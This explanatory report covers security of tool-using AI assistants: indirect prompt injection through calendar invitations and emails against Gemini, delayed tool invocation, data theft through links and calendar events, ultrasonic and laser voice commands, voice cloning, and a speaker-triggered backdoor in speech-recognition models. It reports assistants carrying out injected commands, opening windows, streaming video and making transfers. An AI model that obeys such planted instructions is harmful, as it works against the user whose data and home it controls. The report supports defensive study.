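# Security of AI assistants that make calls, manage calendars and act on other people's messages

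## How an assistant that acts for its user can be misled by what it reads and hears

An AI assistant is a software system, built on a large language model, that takes actions for a user, such as sending email, changing a calendar, turning on the heating or telephoning a restaurant. The language model can only produce output such as text or speech. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model outputs a request for them, for example "list calendar" or "send email". The model's context is all the input available to it when it produces its next output. Such assistants are now everyday products. Google's Gemini works with its users' mail, calendars and home devices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through voice and dictation features.

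The security problem arises because an assistant's context contains both its user's commands and content from other people, such as emails, invitations, web pages and sounds. Someone who can get a sentence into that content may be able to steer another person's assistant.

### One request, step by step

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Gemini's assistants handle a request such as "What is on my calendar today?" One language model responds to the user and coordinates the work. It plans a series of tasks and assigns them to specialised agents (one for the calendar, one for mail, one for the home), each with its own tools. The agents' results go into the session's context, which the coordinating model reads before it calls another tool or answers. Assistants from other companies divide the work differently, but they share this loop of reading, calling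 a tool and reading again.

| Step | What joins the context | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Instructions, a list of tools, saved information about the user | The developer and the user; third parties too, where the saved information comes from mail or shared files |
| The request | "What is on my calendar today?" | The user or, if the assistant listens through a microphone, anyone within earshot |
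| Choice of tool | A call to "list calendar" with today's date | The model, going by everything above |
| Fetched entries | Titles, times, places, descriptions | The user and anyone who has sent the user an invitation |
| Answer | A summary of the day | The model, now going by the entries as well |
| Further action | Perhaps a reminder, or an email to say the user will be late | The model, going by the same context |

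The calendar entries that the assistant fetches are the weak point. A calendar looks like the user's own record, but outsiders can add text to it by sending invitations. Untrusted input is any content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written, spoken or altered, and this includes most entries in a busy person's calendar. Fetched entries also stay in the context after the assistant answers, so a sentence that had no effect on the first question can still influence what the assistant does on the third.

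Suppose a colleague sends the whole office a calendar entry that reads, "Team lunch, 12:30. Please set a reminder to bring a dish." The colleague wrote the second sentence for the guests. If the user asks what the entry says, the assistant only needs to read it out. If it sets the reminder instead, it has carried out a command from the colleague. Setting the reminder would have been right if the user had typed the same words, so what the assistant should do depends on where the sentence came from.

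*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins all the text it is given into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and that language models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Developers can add a warning, and OpenAI's guide for builders of voice assistants advises them to treat the content of a page "as reference data, not instructions". Willison grants that such a warning may make a model less likely to obey instructions in that content, but he would not rely on it, because the same model can respond differently to the same input and a command can be phrased in endless ways.

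### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

In direct prompt injection the user is the attacker, as in Nassi and colleagues' example of a customer who manipulates a company's chatbot into granting discounts. In indirect prompt injection a third party puts instructions into content that the assistant later processes, and the user is the victim. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, distinguish the two by how much the attacker controls, which is the whole input in a direct attack and only the data in an indirect one. This makes the indirect attack harder in one respect,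 since the attacker cannot see what the user will ask and must write instructions that work regardless. But the attacker needs no access to the victim's account, and an attack through the calendar requires only an email address.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules, counts as injection. Chen and colleagues treat it as a form of direct injection. Willison keeps the two separate because developers who equate them tend to dismiss injection as a matter of chatbots saying embarrassing things. His separation seems more useful for assistants with tools, because the content of an injected request can be innocuous. Forwarding an email, for example, breaks no safety rule, but it is a problem if the wrong person asked for it.

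The idea of the indirect attack dates from early 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, questioned the assumption that the person prompting a model is always its user. Microsoft had just added Bing Chat, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, to a sidebar in its Edge browser, where it could read the open page. The researchers found that instructions on the page could steer the chatbot even when the text was invisible to the human reader. They also built test applications on GPT-4 and described what would happen once assistants could handle email. An attacker would send a message, and the assistant, after reading it, would send out private data or forward the message to the user's contacts. Later attacks have largely followed the route the paper predicted, though its demonstrations gave little indication of how often such attacks would work.

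### When the request is spoken

An assistant can handle speech in two basic ways. In a pipeline, one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model works on the transcript, and a third model turns the reply into sound. The first version of ChatGPT Voice used a pipeline. An audio-language model instead converts the sound itself into tokens or numerical features and processes them alongside any text, without a transcript. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still recommends the pipeline to those who want to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run checks before the assistant replies.

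A pipeline that converts speech to text before passing it to a language model can lose track of who spoke. An ordinary transcript of "What is on my calendar today?" reads the same whether the owner, a guest or a television said it. Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026), in *Voices as Handles*, measured how this affects an assistant shared by a household or office. They built conversation histories in which up to ten people had told the assistant different facts about the same subjects, and then had one of those people ask about their own. With transcripts alone, a language model answered 24% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 72% with correct speaker labels added to the transcript, and to 70% with labels from a separate program that grouped the utterances by voice. A developer can therefore recover most of the lost accuracy by adding such a program, but the model then depends heavily on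 its labels. When the researchers deliberately attributed the relevant statements to the wrong people, accuracy fell to 3%.

Audio-language models receive the voice along with the words, but measurements so far suggest that they are poor at recognizing who is talking. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) played pairs of recordings to six such models and asked whether the speaker was the same. The models had equal error rates between 22% and 48%, where the equal error rate is the rate of mistakes at the setting where a system is as likely to accept the wrong speaker as to reject the right one. Guessing gives 50%, and a dedicated speaker-verification program scored under 1%. Four of the six models identified the speaker's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, so they evidently pick up broad features of a voice but miss the finer ones that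 distinguish two women or two men. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model, the best of the group on the standard test, went from 23% to 39% on a harder set without mixed-gender pairs.

Training helps models tell speakers apart, but only up to a point. In *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the best of three untrained open models had an equal error rate of 32%, and training aimed at speaker identity reduced it to about 4%. On a different collection of recordings, the trained model's rate was 17%. At its default setting, it also classified about two thirds of the different-speaker pairs there as the same person, an error that could lead an assistant to give someone else access to its user's calendar. None of these experiments included GPT-Live, the voice model that OpenAI released in July 2026 and describes as better at focusing on the user's voice amid nearby conversation, so the newest products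 may do better than these figures suggest.

Some voice models already act on mistakes about who is speaking. In one test from *Still Between Us?* (2026), a bystander muttered something about double-checking while a user was making a request. GPT-4o's audio model attributed the remark to the user, told the user to go ahead and check, and dropped the request. In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine speech models could keep confidences. One person told the assistant something private, and later either the same voice or another one asked about it. Most of the open models did about as well as chance at deciding when to answer. Even perfect speaker recognition would not be enough, because, as *Voice Agents* (2026) points out, knowing who spoke does not establish what that person may order. For example, an assistant that correctly identifies a ten-year-old should still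 not let the child cancel a parent's appointments.

GPT-Live complicates the division into two designs. It takes in sound directly and can listen while it speaks, but it hands reasoning and tool use to a second model in the background. Developers who connect their own background model receive the conversation as a transcript with start and end times, and OpenAI warns that the transcript may contain mistakes. In that arrangement, the model that chooses the tools works from text. Unless the developer adds speaker recognition separately, that model receives no information about who spoke, although this information matters most when tools are being chosen.

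Assistants also receive audio from outside the conversation. They summarise recordings at users' request and take notes in online meetings, and some fetch audio from messages and web pages on their own. Chen and colleagues note that in a voice chat, a single stretch of audio may contain the user's command, material for the assistant to analyse, or both. Calendar entries that an assistant looks up, by contrast, arrive through a tool, separately from the user's words.

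### Three conditions for harm

An injected instruction can do serious damage only if the assistant has certain capabilities. For data theft, Willison calls the necessary combination the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a means of communicating with the outside. Email is one such means, but a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks can also carry stolen text in its web address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported such thefts between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took, but these fixes did not stop the models from following injected instructions.

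Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the list. Its second condition covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third covers any ability to "change state or communicate externally". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because his own version had left out every harm except data theft. The omission matters for a household assistant, which can do harm by deleting a meeting or opening a window without sending data anywhere. In the combined version, an attack becomes dangerous when the assistant reads untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can act or send data out. The calendar question meets the first two conditions as soon as the entries arrive. If the same session includes a tool for sending mail, it also meets the third.

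Meta's rule is that an assistant working without supervision should have at most two of three powers in one session: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive data or systems, and taking actions or communicating externally. In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a malicious message. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to anything sensitive, or can write only to trusted recipients. But an assistant that ignores strangers will miss an invitation from a new client, and one that cannot see the inbox can do little with email. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent milder harms. For example, an attacker only needs the assistant to read untrusted input to make it announce a false meeting time.

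### Asking the user first

Many of the most useful tasks need all three powers, and Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check for these tasks. The usual safeguard is confirmation, in which the assistant asks the user to approve an action before taking it. Google strengthened its confirmations for sensitive actions after Nassi and colleagues reported that invitations and emails could make Gemini act against its users. OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions and confirmations in their own application rather than rely on instructions to the model. This is sound advice because an ordinary program that blocks any email without a recorded approval will still block it, whatever text a calendar entry contains.

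Asking the user for approval has weaknesses. Meta concedes that people may confirm blindly, and that asking is disruptive or ineffective when the assistant works in the background. A spoken "yes" can only be understood from the question before it, so OpenAI advises developers to save enough of the conversation to interpret short replies. A microphone will also pick up a "yes" from anyone in the room. If the model words the question, it does so with the untrusted input still in its context, and the user may approve a description that does not match the action.

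## Inaudible commands to earlier voice assistants, and recognition of the owner's voice

The problem of microphones accepting a "yes" from anyone predates language models. Earlier voice assistants, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, waited for a wake phrase like "Hey Siri", transcribed the words that followed and ran the matching function. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers showed that they could command these devices by ultrasound, by laser and through the device's own loudspeaker.

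### Ultrasound

People cannot hear sound above about 20,000 hertz, and a voice assistant's microphone is supposed not to pick it up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, found that many microphones do. Their method varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with the waveform of a spoken command. With an ideal microphone, a filter would remove everything above the audible range, leaving nothing. Real microphones and amplifiers distort slightly, and the paper models their output as A·s + B·s², where s is the incoming signal and A and B depend on the hardware. The squared term creates new frequencies, including the differences between the incoming ones. For example, if tones of 25,000 and 25,400 hertz arrive together, the output also contains a tone of 400 hertz, which is within the range of speech. The filter removes the ultrasound but leaves the recovered command.

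The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models and seven speech-recognition systems tested. With laboratory equipment (a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker), its range was between 2 and 175 centimetres, depending on the device, and 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo. A portable version, made from a Samsung phone and less than $3 worth of parts, worked at up to 27 centimetres. A command to put an Apple Watch into airplane mode always succeeded in office-level background noise, but only 80% of the time in café-level noise and 30% in street-level noise. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), published the same month, reported somewhat longer ranges, with 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres.

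An attacker therefore had to stand near the device or leave equipment beside it. Researchers have since been trying to remove that limit. In *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the ultrasound travels through solid material instead of air, which gets it past barriers. The paper also proposes a defence that plays its own ultrasound to disrupt hidden commands without disturbing normal speech.

### Laser light

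Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, used a laser instead of sound to send commands to voice assistants. The microphones in phones and smart speakers have a thin membrane that moves with the air, and a chip that turns the movement into a voltage. The researchers found that light produces a signal when it hits the chip and also when it hits the membrane, probably because it makes the membrane vibrate. A laser whose brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command therefore has the same effect on the microphone as a voice.

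"Light Commands" reports laser attacks on 17 devices, counting an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row. Every device was vulnerable at close range. At 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded from 110 metres away, the full length of the test corridor. Phones needed a 60-milliwatt beam and responded only within 5 to 10 metres. In a more realistic trial, the researchers aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away, and the commands worked through the closed double-glazed window.

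The equipment included a telephoto lens and a geared tripod, and the attacker needed a clear view of the microphone. An owner in the room might notice the device light up or hear it reply, although the attacker could first turn down the volume.

### An Echo that obeyed its own loudspeaker

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo would carry out commands it was playing itself, so an attacker needed no special hardware. Someone alone with the device for about 25 seconds could pair a phone with it over Bluetooth, without a PIN, and return days later to play commands through it. A remote attacker could trick the owner into opening a radio app for Alexa that broadcast commands.

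An Echo normally lowers its playback volume when it detects its wake word, which cut off longer commands. The researchers found a flaw that kept the volume up, and with it they obtained these results on a third-generation Echo Dot:

| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Calling a chosen phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
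| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5 (one wrong item) | Yes |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

The confirmations gave no protection, because the attacker could add a recorded "yes" about six seconds after the request. The attack's main weakness was that people could hear it. In a trial in three households, everyone in the same room noticed the commands, but nobody beyond the adjacent room did.

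Amazon rated the report medium severity and planned fixes for December 2021. The OECD's *Amazon Alexa Vulnerability Enables Self-Issued Malicious Commands* (2022) describes the flaw as patched, but in a summary labelled as AI-generated.

### From fixed commands to free speech

All three attacks succeeded because the devices treated any signal that resembled a command as the owner's. Sugawara and colleagues point out that, without a check on the voice, the devices accepted anyone close enough to be heard as a legitimate user and relied on walls and locked doors to keep everyone else out. An attacker can get past those barriers with ultrasonic equipment left in a room, a laser aimed through a window or a paired phone outside the house.

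The damage was limited because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the makers of these assistants defined the acceptable commands and their effects in advance. An attacker could use only those commands, and usually had to convey each word correctly. Attackers could still do harm where the list included commands for a garage door or a car. Some products required a spoken PIN for such commands, but one smart lock allowed unlimited guesses. Sugawara and colleagues' program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 36 hours.

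A language model removes much of this limit. The attacker can phrase a request in any way, and a single sentence can set off several steps that depend on information the attacker has never seen. For example, an attacker could tell an assistant with access to mail to look up when the owner will be away and send the dates to a stranger. A misheard word probably matters less too, since the model can often infer it from the rest of the request.

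Longer requests are harder to transmit secretly, but this is also becoming easier. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sirens' Whisper* that ordinary loudspeakers can deliver long spoken prompts to assistants built on language models at frequencies that listeners do not notice. They tested this mainly as a way to bypass safety rules, so their success rates do not show how often an assistant would misuse its tools. Attackers can also hide instructions in audible recordings, as in the AudioHijack experiments discussed later.

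### Recognising the owner's voice

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to obey only its owner. In speaker verification, the owner first records a few voice samples. A neural network converts them into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the features of the voice. It does the same with each new utterance, and the software accepts the speaker if the two embeddings are similar enough. A stricter threshold admits fewer strangers but rejects the owner more often, for instance when the owner has a cold.

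Earlier voice assistants made little use of recognition of the owner's voice. Smart speakers had it switched off by default, since several people usually share one. When Sugawara and colleagues turned it on, Google and Alexa speakers refused purchases from unfamiliar voices but still unlocked doors for them. Phones checked the voice only for the wake phrase, so a phone trained to recognise a woman's voice accepted a man's command after she said "Hey Siri".

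Even the check on the wake phrase was weak. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, and 35 of them woke it. Sugawara and colleagues tried the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service on four phones and tablets, and on each device they found a match for a real woman's voice.

Thebaud and colleagues' comparison showed that dedicated verification programs now make few mistakes, but it tested only people speaking in their own voices. An attacker can do better by playing a recording of the owner, which has the features of the owner's voice. An attacker who has no recording of the right words may be able to assemble them from parts of other words. Zhang and colleagues built "Hey Siri" from syllables of words such as "cake" and "city", and both versions they made woke the phone.

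The other option is a cloned voice, produced by software that learns to speak like a particular person. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set their verifier to accept a wrong speaker only once in 10,000 attempts. Clones from the three systems still passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time. The researchers had trained the verifier themselves, using a standard design, although the paper's abstract refers to commercial systems. A bank's or phone maker's product may do better or worse.

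A second program can try to detect artificial speech. The best detector in the same study had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the systems it was trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems. Background noise raised the first rate to 16.24%, but training with noisy examples lowered it to 2.55%. Unfamiliar cloning software is the harder problem, because attackers can choose a program that the detector was not trained on.

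Esposito and colleagues suggest testing whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker, for instance by looking for low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices do not. This would help against both recordings and cloned voices, but only if they reach the assistant through the air.

Recognizing the owner's voice is still useful in a household assistant because it can stop a guest or a television from changing the calendar. It is much less effective against a prepared attack, and it doesn't block instructions that arrive as text in an email or invitation.

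### A hidden trigger that responds to one person's voice

In *You Are the Trigger* (October 2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London describe an attack in which the assistant receives a false command even though its real owner is speaking. They put a backdoor into speech-recognition models. A backdoor is a behaviour that is secretly trained into a model and appears only when a certain trigger is present. In earlier work the trigger was usually something added to the audio. For example, *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2026) used everyday sounds, and altering 5% of the training samples was enough for nearly 100% success. Krčo and colleagues instead use the natural voice of a chosen person as the trigger.

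The attacker needs public recordings of the target and access to the model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a new use. The attacker could be a malicious employee, a compromised supplier or someone who has tampered with a later stage of training. After that, the attacker doesn't need access to the target's device or surroundings, because the backdoor activates when the target talks.

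During training, the model first learns to tell speakers apart, which speech recognition does not normally require. It then learns to produce the attacker's chosen output for the target and correct transcripts for everyone else. Two minutes of real speech, supplemented by 18 minutes from a cloned voice, were enough.

In the simplest test, the model had to replace whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, OpenAI's Whisper-medium did so for 90% of new recordings of her and NVIDIA's Parakeet for 97%, while other people's speech set off the backdoor in less than 2% of cases. Whisper's rate was lower for four other actors, between 50% and 68%.

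In a second test, of an assistant that can make payments, Whisper added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 93% of Dench's transcripts. The researchers passed a sample of the altered transcripts to language models with access to a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer in 48% of cases, GPT-4o in 57%, Claude Sonnet in 71% and Claude Opus in 82%. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures. The request reached the models as part of the user's own message, with nothing to show that the user had not spoken it.

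The attack is much harder to carry out than playing a recording because it requires tampering with the model's training. Developers can also weaken the backdoor by fine-tuning the model further on clean speech, which reduced its success in Whisper to 2.3% or less, even without recordings of the target. This worked less reliably on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, where one set of clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also worked at first, but the researchers largely defeated this by including disguised speech in the backdoor's training.

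Speaker verification does not help here, because the voice is the owner's. Asking the owner to approve the transfer aloud would not be enough either, since the answer would go through the same speech model. In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add or remove a "not" in the target's sentences, and the model did so in 35% of the cases where this was possible. Showing the amount and recipient on a screen and requiring a tap would avoid the compromised model.

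## A calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini act against its user

An attacker can give commands to someone's AI assistant by writing to that person, without imitating their voice. In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues put instructions into the titles of calendar invitations and got Gemini to open an apartment's windows, start the boiler and put the user on camera in a Zoom call. They attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini's mobile app and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, all of which were already available to the public.

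### From an invitation to an open window

The attack on the windows took six steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions in the event's title.
2. Google Calendar adds the event to the user's calendar, if the user's settings allow it.
3. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
4. The calendar agent fetches the events and passes their titles, including the attacker's, to the coordinating model.
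5. Gemini answers the question. The windows stay shut.
6. The user says "thanks", and Gemini has the home agent open the windows.

The invitation's title was mostly plain English. It began with text that imitated the end of a list of events, apparently so that the model would not treat the rest as calendar data. Next came instructions for Gemini to act as an agent for the home, wait until the user said one of a few polite words, and then take a specified action. The last characters imitated the start of a message from the user.

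Anyone who saw such a title in the calendar would probably find it odd, so an attacker has reason to hide it. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, noted that Calendar shows only five events until the user clicks "Show more", according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. An attacker can send several invitations to keep the harmful one out of sight while Gemini still reads it.

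The attack works only if the user asks about the calendar and then replies to the answer. Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack, because people already check their meetings and mail several times a day. The reply is also easy to get, since almost any English word would do in the attack that deleted calendar events. The researchers also expect attacks that need no action from the user, against assistants that process incoming messages automatically, as Apple Intelligence does when it summarises notifications.

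### How the instructions got past Gemini's isolation

Google designed Gemini so that only the coordinating model can start an agent. Each agent works in a private context and returns only its output, so an attacker who takes over the calendar agent should have no way to control the windows.

But the isolation has to let the calendar agent return event titles, or Gemini could not list the user's meetings. Once the coordinating model receives the attacker's title, the instructions in it are in the context of the only model that can start every other agent.

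Google also restricted when Gemini could use certain tools. Nassi and colleagues got round this with delayed tool invocation, in which an injected instruction takes effect only after a later, harmless reply from the user. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the technique in November 2023 while testing Gemini, then called Bard, and described it in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. After reading untrusted content, Gemini would still call its flight and hotel tools, but not the one that gave access to the user's mail and documents. This block lasted only one turn, meaning one request and Gemini's answer to it.

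Rehberger sent an email that told Gemini to wait for the user's next request and then fetch a document about cats from the user's online storage. Gemini summarised the email without fetching anything. When the user made another request, it retrieved the document and displayed its text. Under Google's rule, an action counted as suspicious if it came straight after Gemini read a stranger's text, but not if it followed a new message from the user, even one unrelated to the action.

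In February 2025 Rehberger used the same method on Gemini's long-term memory, which stores information about a user for later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document about Albert Einstein with instructions hidden in it. Gemini summarised the document and, as the instructions required, offered to tell the user more. Replying "yes", "sure" or even "no" triggered Gemini to save false facts, including that the user was 102 years old.

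Google rated the memory attack as low in both likelihood and impact, although it had known of the technique behind it for more than a year. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before every sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered a conversation. That would protect later turns too, but an assistant that starts the day by reading its user's mail would then have to ask about nearly everything it did afterwards.

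### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes. The table gives their risk rating for each outcome. An asterisk marks the three outcomes that they argued for based on other results but did not demonstrate.

| Class | What the injected text does | Outcomes and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers within one session | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing* (very high) |
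| Long-term memory poisoning | Puts a false entry into Gemini's saved information | Disinformation* (low) |
| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that fetched the text use another of its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Makes Gemini start a different agent | Opening windows (critical), starting a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Makes Gemini open another app on the phone | Zoom video (critical), stolen email (critical), self-spreading email* (critical), stolen meeting titles (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

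The last class of attacks worked only on Android, where Gemini has an agent that can open links and apps. It gave the attacker access to those apps' functions. In the Zoom attack, the invitation's title contained an instruction for Gemini to open a link to the attacker's meeting. The phone passed the link to the Zoom app, which joined the meeting and streamed video of the user.

The attacker needed two invitations to steal the meeting titles. One contained an instruction for Gemini to add to its answer a web address ending with the names of the day's events. The other contained an instruction to open that address when the user said thanks. The phone's browser then requested the page from a server the attacker could monitor, and the server's log recorded six meeting titles.

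The email theft worked similarly but started from an email. It leaked a message's subject line rather than its text, although the researchers treated the emails themselves as compromised when they rated the attack "critical". In the self-spreading version, an attacker would extract addresses from the stolen mail and send the same instructions to the victim's contacts.

### How the researchers scored the risk

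Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated the possible harm to the user's money, daily operations, safety and privacy on a five-level scale from negligible to critical, and the worst of the four became the threat's impact. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The window attack received these scores:

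| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | The attacker needs roughly a computing graduate's skills |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attack can happen at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker must know the user's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The user only has to do something routine |

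The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and scores of 2.4 or higher count as "very likely". The researchers rated the safety impact as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical, because someone could photograph the resident. A grid combines "very likely" and "critical" into a critical risk.

The top rating therefore depends on the photographs, since the grid gives only "very high" for the burglar alone. The photographs are also the more convincing danger, because WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes shutters rolling up in the demonstration rather than windows opening.

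Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The higher figure probably comes from counting the Zoom attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email.

This result depends mostly on how the researchers judged the harm, and very little on the likelihood scores. In the grid, any threat with at least a moderate impact is rated high or worse if its likelihood averages 1.8 or more, and all 14 threats meet that threshold. Some of the judgements about harm are debatable. For example, the researchers count a stranger switching the lights on or off as a moderate harm to safety, which makes it a high risk, while deleting someone's meetings is only a medium one.

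They also estimated the risk that would remain if developers adopted a set of defences:

- The assistant would ask for confirmation before it acted on outside data.
- It would start no more than one agent per step.
- It would plan each request twice, with and without the outside content, and ask the user if the resulting actions differed.
- A simple filter would look for the @ sign that users type to call an agent.

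The filter would have missed the study's own Zoom invitation because it contained no @ sign. Comparing two plans would catch many attacks, but it would also interrupt requests such as "Email whoever is organising my next meeting", where the action is supposed to depend on the calendar.

The researchers assumed that, with all the defences in place, an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. These requirements lower the average likelihood score to about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". The six most serious threats, including the Zoom call and the opened windows, drop to medium risk, and the other eight drop to low or very low.

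Nobody tested this estimate, and one extra point on any of the six factors would change it. The average would rise to 1.33, above the "unlikely" band's limit of 1.2, and the six most serious threats would return to high. Preparation that took weeks instead of months would add that point.

### Calendar settings and missing success rates

The researchers attacked only their own accounts, which protected other people but limits what we can conclude from the results. They recorded videos showing that the attacks can work, but did not report how many attempts each one took. The attacks may have worked nearly every time or only once in twenty attempts. None of the six likelihood factors covers this success rate, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt.

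Google and the researchers also disagree about whether the invitations would have reached an ordinary user's calendar. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Calendar can be set to add every invitation automatically, add only those from known senders, or wait until the user responds by email. Known senders include the user's contacts, people in the same organisation and anyone the user has dealt with before. Andy Wen, a security director for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that they had also carried out some attacks through email subjects and document titles.

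The default may depend on the type of account. A help page from the scheduling company Calendly, *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, gives the default as known senders only. But Brown University's default was to accept invitations from everyone until 2026, when the university tightened it because of a rise in calendar phishing (Grossi, 2026, *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*). According to thenote.app, "From everyone" is also the default for a control that Google gave workplace administrators in August 2026.

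The stricter setting should keep a stranger's first invitation off the calendar. It would not stop invitations from a colleague, a boss or a former friend, all of whom Nassi and colleagues consider possible attackers. It also would not stop emails, which the researchers used for the Zoom call and the email theft. But they describe attacking the home only through calendar invitations, so the setting might well have prevented a stranger from opening the windows.

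### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and met with the company online on March 6. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences, and on June 26 it asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. The researchers presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, on August 10.

Google's statement describes the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it video of them. Google still treated the problem as urgent. It strengthened its confirmations, introduced stricter handling of links and improved its detection of injected instructions, then reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences worked. Wen told WIRED that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare".

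The fix for the simple form of delayed tool invocation seems to still work. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Gemini refused every time a SafeBreach researcher tried the technique again. The researcher then used trial and error with ordinary messages to find another way to get a usable "yes" from the user. This makes the forecast that attackers would need graphics processors and months of preparation look optimistic.

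Wen hopes that, with layered defences, everyday users will eventually not have to worry much about prompt injection. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, praises the study but, like Willison, considers the weakness inherent in current language models. He argues that developers cannot block such attacks as a class without new basic science. Both could be right if defences make successful attacks rare but not impossible, though even rare successes may be too many when an assistant controls a home.

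### A later attack that stayed inside the calendar

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that the instructions were in the event's description this time, rather than its title. They made Gemini create a new event and write a summary of the user's private meetings in its description. According to Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026), the summary included titles, times and attendees, and could include confidential topics. The attacker could read the summary if the new event was visible to others in the organisation or to anyone with the invitation link.

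Nassi and colleagues needed a phone's browser to get meeting titles out, but in Miggo's attack the calendar supplied the instructions, held the private data and carried it to the attacker. An assistant that can only read and write a single calendar may therefore have all three powers that Meta's rule warns against combining. Handling links more strictly and separating the calendar agent from other agents do not help, because the attack needs neither a web address nor another agent.

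Gemini had to read the malicious event for the attack to work, although SecurityWeek describes the attack as requiring no user interaction. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) notes that Gemini reads the full details of events to answer questions about the user's schedule, so an ordinary question about the schedule would be enough to start the attack, without a trigger word.

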